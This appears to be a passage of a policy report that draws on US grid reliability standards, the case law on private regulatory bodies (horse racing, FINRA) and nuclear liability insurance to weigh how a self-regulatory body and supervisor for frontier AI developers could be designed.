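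If NERC responds inadequately to such an order, section 215 lets FERC take any "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to secure compliance, so Thomas goes too far in writing that FERC cannot impose consequences. But the strongest action, withdrawing NERC's certification, would be hard to use when no other body is ready to take over. FERC could keep rejecting weak drafts from NERC, but the old rule would stay in force in the meantime. That supports Thomas's proposal to let an AI supervisor write the rule itself.

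### The Metcalf attack and the standard that followed

On April 16, 2013, someone with a rifle disabled a large substation at Metcalf, near San Jose, California. Substations connect power lines and change their voltage, and their transformers can take months to replace. Grid operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power. No mandatory standard at the time required utilities to protect substations from such an attack, and NERC wrote CIP-014 in response.

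| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at Metcalf | April 16, 2013 | |
| FERC orders a standard | March 7, 2014 | 325 |
| NERC submits CIP-014-1 | May 23, 2014 | 77 |
| FERC proposes to approve it, with changes | July 17, 2014 | 55 |
| FERC approves it and orders one change | November 20, 2014 | 126 |
| FERC approves the corrected version, CIP-014-2 | July 14, 2015 | 236 |
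| Final compliance deadline | November 24, 2016 | 499 |

The whole process took about three years and seven months, and NERC's drafting was one of the quickest parts. FERC had given it 90 days, and NERC finished 13 days early by shortening its usual comment and ballot periods. The government took much longer to decide it wanted a standard. Some of that delay may have been reasonable caution. Even in March 2014, FERC commissioner John Norris warned against overreacting to Metcalf, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs NERC to Propose Mandatory Reliability Standards Regarding Physical Security Risks*.

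FERC told NERC what the standard had to achieve but did not prescribe walls or cameras. Owners would have to identify their critical facilities, assess the threats to them and carry out a security plan, and someone else would have to check the work. FERC also wanted a procedure that would let it add facilities to an owner's list or remove them, but NERC left this out. In July FERC proposed to make NERC add it, and most commenters objected. FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) explains that the commission then dropped the idea, partly because of the policy problems it would raise, and decided to rely on audits and enforcement.

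FERC did insist on changing one word in NERC's draft, which covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread instability". FERC objected that "widespread" was undefined, so each owner could read it narrowly and protect fewer sites. It told NERC to delete the word or find another solution. NERC deleted it, and FERC approved the corrected version almost eight months after its order. If FERC had had the SEC's power to amend rules, it could probably have deleted the word itself in November 2014, because it had already proposed the deletion that July and heard the arguments against it.

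NERC also wrote the threshold that decides which substations an owner must study. The standard covers every substation operating at 500 kilovolts or more. It covers a lower-voltage substation if it connects to at least three others at 200 kilovolts or above and its lines total more than 3,000 points. A line of 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points and a line of 300 to 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300. A substation with two 345-kilovolt lines and one 230-kilovolt line, each running to a different substation, totals 2 × 1,300 + 700 = 3,300 points, so its owner must study it. With three 230-kilovolt lines, it would total 2,100 and the standard would not cover it. NERC took these criteria from a cybersecurity standard, and FERC had already accepted them as technically sound.

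The score only determines which substations the owner must study, and the owner then judges which of those are critical. An unaffiliated reviewer checks the list, but the owner may reject the reviewer's advice by documenting a sound technical reason. An AI developer would have much the same discretion if it decided whether its own model was dangerous and could overrule an outside assessor in writing.

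The early results were fairly good, though most of the evidence came from NERC itself. By February 2018 NERC had audited about 45 percent of the companies with critical substations and found no major failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security*. NERC had identified 19 cases of noncompliance. It rated eight as minimal or moderate risk and was still reviewing the other 11. Two of the eight led to fines. NERC does not publish the detailed findings because they could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot easily check how strict the audits were.

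The next major revision was much slower. After more attacks on substations in late 2022, FERC told NERC on December 15 to study whether CIP-014 covered the right sites, its risk assessment was adequate, and every substation on the main grid needed a minimum level of protection. NERC recommended improving the risk assessment but not setting a common minimum. Its drafters began work in 2023 and went through several rounds of comments and ballots. In 2025 they were still dealing with objections about how much lost generation or demand was unacceptable, and whether one deadline should be 36 months or 60.

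NERC's board adopted the result, CIP-014-4, on June 17, 2026, after 80 percent approval in the ballot, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC approved it on September 10, according to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's blog post *CIP-014-4 Approved*, and set a deadline of October 1, 2028, nearly six years after it asked for the study. The technical questions were harder than in 2014, but FERC had also not given NERC a 90-day deadline for a new standard. The grid's record suggests that an industry body can move fast but needs a deadline to do so.

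### What the exclusion adds and what it costs

If section 215 had no exclusions and relied only on FERC's approval, NERC could propose that every utility keep a 15 percent reserve margin, and its engineers could show that this would make blackouts rarer. FERC would have to give their view due weight and might well find the standard reasonable. The states would then lose control over a large part of their customers' bills, even though NERC and FERC had both acted in good faith. Agency approval protects the public when the agency disagrees with the industry body, but an express exclusion also works when they agree, because it binds both of them and gives a state a specific provision to cite in court.

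The exclusion leaves owners free to build if they choose. Under CIP-014, a utility may add a substation to make the grid less dependent on an existing one, and count this toward its security plan. In its July 2014 proposal, FERC suggested that reducing this dependence might matter more than guarding the site, since no guard can stop every attack. But neither FERC nor NERC could use section 215 to require the new substation, so a utility could choose a fence instead because it was cheaper.

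The harm is greater when supply runs short. In February 2021, a severe cold spell in Texas froze power plants and disrupted their gas supply. The grid operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. The state counted 246 deaths. This was partly a success by the definition in section 215, because the cuts averted the uncontrolled collapse that reliability standards exist to prevent. Texas had chosen not to require a reserve margin, and NERC could not impose one.

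The exclusion was not the main cause of the disaster, however. Many Texas plants could not run in the cold, and NERC had the authority to require existing plants to protect against freezing. FERC and NERC staff had recommended such protection after a similar freeze in 2011, but NERC issued only a voluntary guideline, and the first mandatory winter standards took effect in 2023. RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reports that the board later had to use a special power to send a new version to FERC because the industry ballot had not approved it. People can blame an exclusion for failures that happened because an industry body did not use its powers.

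Data centers have made the distinction between reliability and adequacy more important. When voltage dips, many of them switch to their own backup power at once, and the sudden drop in demand can destabilize the grid. About 1,500 megawatts of data center demand disconnected this way in Virginia in July 2024. NERC had been planning standards on its own schedule, but on July 16, 2026, FERC ordered it to file them by December 31, along with criteria for bringing data centers directly under its rules. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the schedule was "not optional", according to Power Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. The standards can govern how a data center behaves when voltage dips, but they cannot require anyone to build the power plants to supply it. Section 215 requires NERC to assess periodically whether supply is adequate, but under that section NERC can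 respond to a predicted shortfall only by publishing a warning. In 2024 it warned that more than half of North America faced an elevated or high risk of shortfalls within ten years.

A legislature could use a similar exclusion to keep an AI body and its supervisor from setting insurance requirements or safety budgets, but it would then have to assign those subjects to someone else. The grid exclusion was tolerable because state commissions already had the power and staff to require capacity. No state agency has comparable experience deciding how much an AI developer should set aside against a catastrophe. The boundary would also be harder to draw. Requiring a new power plant is easy to distinguish from regulating how an existing one runs, but a rule that a developer must monitor its models around the clock also, in effect, sets how many people it must employ. A developer could challenge such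 a rule as a disguised safety budget, so the statute would need to state that the body may require safety work even when it is expensive.

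## Horse racing: how much power the US Constitution lets a private body hold

Congress stopped NERC from requiring new power plants, though the Constitution didn't oblige it to. But under the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional limit that applies to every subject, a private body may propose rules and help enforce them only if a public authority keeps control of the result. Judges disagree about how much control is enough, and in recent years they have argued about it mostly in lawsuits over horse racing. The outcome will affect any AI body that Congress creates.

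### The coal and railroad cases

The leading early case, *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), concerned a 1935 law that put a 15 percent tax on coal sales and refunded most of it to companies that accepted an industry code. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every company under the code had to observe those hours, including companies that had not agreed to them. No official had to approve the terms. The Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because this arrangement, which it called "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", gave some companies power over others whose interests might be opposed to theirs.

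Congress passed a new coal law in 1937. Local boards of coal producers would propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), filed in one of the horse-racing cases, stresses that the boards were subordinate to the commission and that the commission determined the prices. The producers still drafted the minimum prices for their own coal, in which they had a strong financial interest.

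The Amtrak litigation began with a 2008 law that required Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, to write punctuality standards jointly with a federal agency. If the two could not agree, an arbitrator would decide. Freight railroads own most of the track that Amtrak uses, and they could face an investigation and damages if they made its trains late. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, struck the law down, reasoning that Amtrak was a private company and that the agency could not insist on its own view. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015 because it regarded Amtrak as part of the government for this purpose. The government owned most of Amtrak's stock and chose most of its board.

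In 2016 the D.C. Circuit faulted the law on a different ground, holding that it violated due process by letting a self-interested company regulate others that competed with it for use of the track. In 2018 the court fixed this by removing only the arbitration clause. Without an arbitrator, Amtrak could not impose a standard unless the agency agreed to it.

The most recent horse-racing ruling, the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), quotes the D.C. Circuit's 2013 summary of the test, under which private parties may propose regulations if the agency "retains the discretion to approve, disapprove, or modify them". The agency does not have to write the first draft, but it must be free to reject or change any draft it disagrees with.

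### The horse-racing Act and its repair

State commissions regulated thoroughbred racing until 2020, when Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act after doping scandals and years of calls for national rules. Under the Act, a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes the rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with the Authority and obey its rules. Four of its nine directors come from the industry and five from outside.

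Congress copied most of this from securities law but left out the supervisor's power to change the private body's rules. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act, even if it thought the rule unwise. When some people objected to the Authority's proposed rules on which horseshoes horses could wear in races, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view.

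The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in November 2022 that this was unconstitutional. The court said the key difference between the two schemes was the SEC's power to amend FINRA's rules under section 19 of the Exchange Act. About six weeks later, Congress amended the horse-racing Act to give the FTC a nearly identical power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules.

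The horsemen's associations that had sued argued that the Authority still wrote the rules and that the FTC still had to approve any consistent with the Act. The Fifth Circuit answered that the Authority's drafting of rules had never been the problem. A proposed rule must also be consistent with the rules the FTC has approved, and the FTC now has the final say over those. The associations also complained that a bad rule could bind people while the FTC was rewriting it. The judges replied that the FTC could prevent this, for example by delaying the date new rules take effect.

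All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking provisions have upheld them. These rulings seem right under the 1940 coal case, although the FTC's control may be mostly formal. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* points out that the Authority's rules bind people just as before unless the FTC acts. Courts have asked whether the FTC can change a rule and have paid much less attention to how often it does.

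FERC's power over grid standards probably passes the test too, even though FERC cannot edit a standard. It may refuse one it does not consider to be in the public interest, whereas the FTC originally could not refuse a rule on policy grounds.

### The dispute over enforcement

The Authority can also issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and suspensions, and ask courts for injunctions. For doping cases, it hires a separate organization, which tests the horses and brings the charges. A trainer who loses can have an FTC judge decide the case from scratch, and the commission itself may then do the same. The penalty applies during this review unless the judge or the commission pauses it.

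The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held in 2023 that this gave the FTC enough control. The FTC can regulate the Authority's methods in advance and reverse its penalties afterward. The Eighth Circuit agreed in 2024, with one judge dissenting, as US Trotting News reported. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in July 2024. In its view, review after a search or a penalty comes too late to count as control, and the FTC also lacks several powers that the SEC has over FINRA. The law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) lists three of them, shown in the last three rows here.

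| Supervisor's power | FTC under the 2020 Act | FTC since the amendment | SEC over FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a rule for policy reasons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reconsider a penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforce the rules itself | No | No | Yes |
| Remove the body's directors | No | No | Yes |
| Withdraw the body's recognition | No | No | Yes |

The Supreme Court kept the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold in October 2024, so the Authority continued to operate. On June 27, 2025, the Court decided a related case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and a private company helps it calculate how much telecommunications firms must pay in. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company had to follow the FCC's rules and the FCC would reconsider any of the company's decisions on request. Justice Elena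 Kagan wrote that an agency that keeps its decision-making power "may enlist private parties to give it recommendations", according to Horse Racing Nation's *Supreme Court returns HISA cases to lower courts for review*.

Three days later the Court vacated the horse-racing judgments of all three appeals courts and told them to reconsider in light of that decision. The two courts that have since ruled both reached the same result as before. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again on December 17, 2025. Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the FTC had "the final say" over the Act's main rulemaking and enforcement provisions, according to BloodHorse's *Sixth Circuit Again Holds HISA Constitutional*. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit again declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional and held that the FCC case made no difference.

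The two courts agree on much of the law but disagree about the status of a penalty the FTC has not yet reviewed. The Department of Justice uses the rule on how often a jockey may strike a horse as an example. The Authority watches a video of the race and finds a violation, and the FTC can then watch the same video and reach its own conclusion. In the Department's view, the Authority has only made a recommendation. That describes a fine well if the jockey does not have to pay before the FTC decides, but it describes a search poorly because the FTC cannot undo a search by reviewing it later.

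The form of the lawsuit may matter more than this disagreement. The challengers want the courts to strike down the enforcement provisions in every case, so they must show that no application of them would be constitutional. The jockey example may be enough to defeat that claim. The Sixth Circuit left other questions about enforcement for a case involving an actual penalty. The government therefore seems to have the better argument on this challenge, but trainers who have been through a search or suspension could still win later, and several have already sued.

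At the end of August 2026, the Authority could propose binding rules because the FTC could change them. It could enforce them under the Sixth Circuit's ruling but not under the Fifth Circuit's. The Fifth Circuit had put its own judgment on hold, so the Authority still operated in most of the country, with exceptions including Louisiana and West Virginia. The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision by July. Oklahoma and other challengers had asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, and the government and the Authority had asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's. On August 28, the Department of Justice urged the Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case first. The law firm Jones Walker thought the Court would probably take up the dispute.

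### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA lost part of a case about its enforcement in November 2024, even though the SEC has greater powers over it. Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, had raised an account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled for this and other conduct, and told it to stop certain practices at once. While Alpine's appeal within FINRA was pending, FINRA accused it of violating the order to stop thousands of times and opened an expedited case to expel it.

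If FINRA had expelled Alpine in the expedited case, the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine could have asked the SEC to suspend the expulsion during the review, but the SEC could have refused, and a brokerage that has to stop trading may not survive until the review ends. Alpine asked the courts to halt the case, arguing among other things that FINRA was exercising government power without enough supervision.

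The D.C. Circuit agreed that Alpine would probably win on this point. A broker generally needs FINRA membership to do business lawfully, so expulsion closes the firm, and FINRA, a private body, would have made that decision before any public official reviewed its merits. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the order or the time for seeking review had run out, but let it continue the expedited case.

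The ruling is narrow because the court was deciding on a preliminary injunction and found only that Alpine was likely to succeed. It did not decide whether FINRA may impose lesser penalties before the SEC reviews them. FINRA's own rules delay most of those penalties if the member appeals to the SEC, which makes them easier to defend. The court also left open whether FINRA's hearing officers are federal officers whom the government must appoint. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding. The decision did not affect FINRA's power to propose rules.

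### What an AI body could do

An AI body could publish a test for biological-weapons capability without constitutional difficulty, as any trade association can now, and developers could ignore it. The Cato Institute essay distinguishes voluntary protocols and nonbinding evaluations from compulsory ones on constitutional grounds, and the cases support this distinction.

Making the test compulsory requires a public decision. The simplest method would be for the supervisor to approve a particular version, with the power to reject or rewrite it for policy reasons. A statute requiring developers to pass "the body's current test" would be much riskier, because each time the body revised its questions, it would change developers' legal duties without any official's agreement. Thomas's first plan, which let new benchmarks take effect before the supervisor had reviewed them, might be upheld because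 some FINRA rules already work that way, but his later plan, which requires prior approval for every rule, is safer.

Inspections are harder to arrange. A developer's test records, internal messages and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are among its most valuable secrets, and if a court later ruled that an inspector should not have seen them, the ruling could not undo the disclosure. A statute could let the AI body ask for documents but require the supervisor to sign any subpoena or search order. This would meet the Fifth Circuit's objection to private searches and add little work, since the supervisor would deal with only a dozen or so companies.

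For fines, the body could propose an amount, and the developer would owe nothing until the supervisor had reviewed the case or the time for an appeal had passed. The statute should also let the supervisor bring its own cases, a power the SEC has but the FTC lacks under the horse-racing Act. These two provisions would answer most of the Fifth Circuit's objections to that Act. Fines might still be open to challenge because agency review does not provide a jury, and the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people have a right to one when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. Trainers have raised similar claims against the Authority.

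Blocking a release is closest to what FINRA tried to do to Alpine. A developer that could not sell its main model might lose billions of dollars, and the model could be out of date by the time the developer won an appeal. If the AI body alone could impose the block, *Alpine* suggests that a court would probably stop it. But the *Alpine* remedy leaves the member in business until the agency has finished its review. That could be dangerous if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can reliably recall a model's weights after the developer publishes them.

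Congress could handle this by making the government responsible for blocking a release. A statute might forbid releasing a frontier model until the supervisor has cleared it, and let the AI body test the model and recommend a decision. Alternatively, the body could refer an urgent case to the supervisor, which would issue a temporary order within, say, 48 hours. The Cato Institute essay suggests fixed deadlines for agency review, a single designated court for appeals, and rules on whether a developer may deploy the model with interim safeguards while it appeals. It is less clear how a court would rule if the body only withheld a certificate from a model that had never been on sale, since *Alpine* concerned a firm already in business. The harm to the developer could be just as great, so Congress would be unwise to rely on that difference.

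### Two objections to an AI body

Some critics think no amount of agency approval would be enough. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, published in August by the Washington Legal Foundation, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. He relies on the Appointments Clause, not private nondelegation. The clause requires the Senate to confirm the President's choice of senior federal officers, but Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking ones. Morgan says FINRA's staff do officers' work when they examine firms, enforce federal law and write regulations, yet nobody has appointed them in any of these ways. He argues this even though he acknowledges that the SEC can approve, edit or veto FINRA's rules.

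The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim against the Authority, even though it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. It relied on *Lebron*, a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, which held that a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law to pursue public goals and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. No official appoints the Authority's directors, so the judges treated it as private and held that the Appointments Clause did not apply. The Cato Institute objected in its brief in the horse-racing litigation that this makes the problem worse, because Congress could then avoid the clause by giving federal power to people whom no official had chosen. This is a serious argument, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it for a body like FINRA. Lower courts have been reluctant to accept it, probably in part because doing so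 would upset an arrangement that has existed since the 1930s.

Congress could avoid the dispute by having the supervisor appoint the AI body's board. It did this in 2002 for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The SEC appoints that board's members, and companies and brokers fund it through fees. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the appointments, though it struck down a restriction on removing the members. Such a board can still pay more than the civil service, so an AI version could keep one of the main advantages of an SRO. But it would be an industry-funded government regulator, and developers would have no votes on it. Having officials appoint most of the directors without following the constitutional procedure could be worse than either choice, because the body might count as part of the government and be unconstitutional for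 that reason.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas takes a less absolute position in a paper on SSRN, an online archive of working papers. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) gives the abstract. Frazier finds a serious case for delegating considerable authority to private experts, partly because of their expertise and speed. He adds that other countries may accept an independent evaluation system more readily than one run by the US government alone. But he calls the case incomplete and warns that its supporters may be overlooking the constitutional barriers and the repeated failures of earlier self-regulation.

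Thomas makes the usual reply that government approval of the rules and review of the penalties cure the constitutional defect. This reply is strong for rules, since even the Fifth Circuit accepts it. For enforcement, it depends on which circuit is right, and after *Alpine* the review has to come before the most severe penalties take effect. The delay from such supervision predicted in the Cato Institute essay would probably matter less in AI than in brokerage, because FINRA disciplines hundreds of firms and individuals a year, whereas an AI supervisor might have to decide on a few releases a month.

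### What the Constitution leaves to Congress

The doctrine does not list subjects that are off limits to private bodies. In 1940 the Supreme Court let coal producers propose the price of coal. Two years earlier, in the Maloney Act, Congress had barred brokers' associations from fixing their members' minimum profits. The Constitution therefore allowed private bodies to propose prices, but Congress had good reason to withhold that power.

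The same is true of the most sensitive AI rules. An AI body could constitutionally propose the FLOP threshold for membership, the amount of insurance that developers must carry or the test score that stops a release, as long as the supervisor could refuse or change the proposal. The objection that its members would gain from rules that suit them concerns policy, not the Constitution. A scheme that lacks public control is unconstitutional even if its subject is harmless. The original horse-racing Act failed in court partly because the FTC could not question a rule about horseshoes.

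The Constitution puts more limits on who makes the decisions. Under the due process ruling in the Amtrak litigation, a self-interested company may not regulate its competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected the horsemen's due process claim against the Authority. People from outside the industry hold five of the Authority's nine seats, and the horsemen had not shown that its directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. An AI body that gave each developer a seat would be more vulnerable to such a claim, especially if employees of several developers voted on whether to block a rival's model. To reduce that risk, the body could give independent directors a majority on the board and keep industry directors out of individual cases. Thomas's comparison with FINRA's board supports an independent majority, but keeping industry directors out of individual cases may matter more in court.

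Ordinary administrative law may also limit how the body raises money. The Authority at first charged more where races carried larger prizes, and Churchill Downs, the company that runs the Kentucky Derby, sued after receiving a bill of roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal district court in Kentucky held the formula "arbitrary and capricious", according to FBT Gibbons, and the Authority has since moved to charging for each horse that starts a race. An AI body would face a similar choice between charging by revenue, which puts most of the cost on the largest developers, and charging by model, which is harder on small ones.

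## Nuclear power: financial cover set by law, and its equivalent for AI developers

Horse racing's private Authority charges fees only to pay for its own work. Owners of nuclear power plants must also have money available to compensate the public after an accident. Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, set the amount, and the NRC writes the binding safety rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded and funds, sets standards for running the plants well but has no statutory power and no role in setting the financial cover.

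### The NRC's rules and INPO's standards

One binding NRC rule requires a plant's owner to show that if a pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. INPO's standards cover matters such as how one crew hands over to the next, how managers follow up minor faults and how operators train for emergencies.

Utilities created INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, so about half the reactor core melted. A valve had also stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months before the accident, but nobody had made sure other operators learned from it.

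INPO sends teams to inspect and grade each plant, and the teams include experienced staff from other utilities. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. It cannot fine a utility or close a plant, so it relies mostly on peer pressure. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings, and INPO took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

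INPO also gets some of its influence from an insurance rule. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require property insurance to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and only one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), provides it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. NEIL is a mutual, owned by the utilities it insures, and it requires them to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance that the NRC requires, which makes membership close to compulsory even though no statute mandates it.

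Trout reports that commentators have found INPO very effective. Its effect is hard to separate from the NRC's, since the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Both have missed serious problems. They had inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years before workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

A 1983 law directed the NRC to set training requirements for plant staff, but the NRC only issued a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation of training programs. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough because the statement did not bind utilities. The NRC adopted a binding rule in 1993, and it still accepts INPO's accreditation as a way to comply. Under an AI statute, the government could likewise require adequate testing and accept the industry body's test protocol as a way to comply.

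The NRC's control of the binding rules does not guarantee that they will stay strict. In July 2026 it proposed to rewrite much of its licensing framework, and its chairman said the changes would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal covers eight parts of the NRC's regulations, but not the one on financial cover.

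### What the Price-Anderson Act requires

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a reactor's owner can owe the public after an accident, and requires owners to be able to pay up to that limit. Private liability insurance on the plant where the accident happens covers the damage first. If the damage exceeds that coverage, the owners of all the large reactors in the country pay equal shares of the rest. These payments are called retrospective premiums because the owners owe them only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts.

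| Source of money | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | Insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158.0 million each | 95 × $158.0 million = $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more each | 95 × $7.9 million = $0.75 billion |
| Total | | $16.26 billion |

The owners are not liable for anything above the total. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Until Congress acted, the victims would bear the rest of the loss. The industry's retrospective premiums make up the tier above the $500 million in private insurance, although Thomas writes that the government provides it.

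Victims might also have to wait for compensation, because an owner need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full $158.0 million would take more than six years. No accident has yet required these payments. The largest set of claims, from Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million, well within the private insurance available at the time.

An accident like the one at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 could exceed the limit. Damage to the public from that accident has come to more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The US limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors involved would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. That would leave more than $42 billion in damage for Congress or the victims to cover.

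Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money and might otherwise wait longer or receive nothing. Owners also give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

The Act sets the amount of private cover mainly by a formula. Owners of large reactors must carry the maximum liability insurance "available from private sources", according to the statute's text on OpenJurist, a legal website. The American Nuclear Society notes that the NRC raised the requirement from $450 million to $500 million from January 2024, after insurers became willing to sell the higher amount. Congress set the limit on retrospective premiums and requires an inflation adjustment every five years. The utilities therefore have no vote on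 the amount, which depends on what insurers will sell and what Congress has enacted.

The most an owner can owe also depends on what the law counts as one reactor. The Act would treat a plant of six small 120-megawatt reactors as a single reactor, so its owner would owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. An AI law would likewise have to choose whether to charge per developer, per model or per training run.

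### Insurance for AI developers

No US state or federal law requires frontier developers to carry insurance against a catastrophe, prove that they could pay for one, contribute to a pooled fund or spend a minimum amount on safety. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

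Compulsory liability insurance would be the closest equivalent to the first layer of nuclear cover. It would secure money for victims up to the policy limit and give insurers a reason to inspect developers, since an insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Gabriel Weil, 2026) proposes that the government set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent, while insurers judge how risky each developer is. Insurers could base premiums on training compute, safety evaluations and how widely a developer deploys its models, and charge more when a model is hard to evaluate.

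Liability insurance pays only if the developer is liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause, so victims would not need to prove negligence or a defect. Covered events would include those that kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The summary lists no duty to insure. Without one, a developer that lacked enough money could still leave most of its victims unpaid.

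By contrast, an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for comparable disasters if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), and Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Nuclear operators also got a limit on their liability, but in exchange they gave up most of their defenses and promised billions of dollars for victims, which is much more than the Illinois bill would require of AI developers.

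One way for a legislature to set the amount of compulsory insurance is to copy the nuclear formula and require as much as insurers are willing to sell. The requirement would grow with the market, but it might stay small for years. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which proposes a narrow mandate for a few frontier developers, predicts that the supply of insurance will fail at amounts much above $500 million. Thomas notes that airlines insure a single aircraft for between $750 million and $2 billion.

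Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are more optimistic. They expect insurers to offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if the insurance industry shares data and agrees on standards, and they think private markets could absorb a catastrophe with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. Some caution is warranted because Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and many of his coauthors work for insurers or brokers. But the figures may still be consistent, since insurers may be able to absorb a large loss spread across many policies and still refuse to sell one developer a very large policy.

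Another method is to start from the harm. If a law defines a catastrophe as $1 billion in damage, it could at least require developers to be able to pay $1 billion. Trout would go much higher, with compulsory insurance and a cap on liability well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, though he doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful. Some cap is probably necessary, since insurers need to know the most they could lose. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as one of its criteria for an insurable risk. But no insurer could cover anything close to $200 billion, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

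### Other ways to secure the money

A developer could instead prove that it can pay from its own resources. Under Price-Anderson, primary cover may include self-insurance and contractual guarantees as well as private insurance. A legislature could set the total and let developers choose the mix. For example, a developer that had to prove it could pay $2 billion might buy $500 million of insurance and put $1.5 billion of Treasury bills in a trust.

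This would secure money for victims, but without an outside insurer to judge the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries if the law allowed it. The law would also have to specify which assets count. A developer's own shares would be worth much less after its model caused a disaster, and so would its stakes in other AI companies. A rule could count such assets at less than their market value, as the SEC's net capital rule does with a broker's securities.

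A pooled fund would secure more money than any one developer could offer. Weil suggests making every frontier developer liable for a share of the damage from a catastrophe that any of them causes, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators. The fund's maximum is the number of members multiplied by the limit for each, so 12 developers would each have to promise $1.25 billion to match the $15 billion pledged for 95 reactors. Members could instead pay in proportion to revenue or training compute, though a small developer with a dangerous model would then contribute little.

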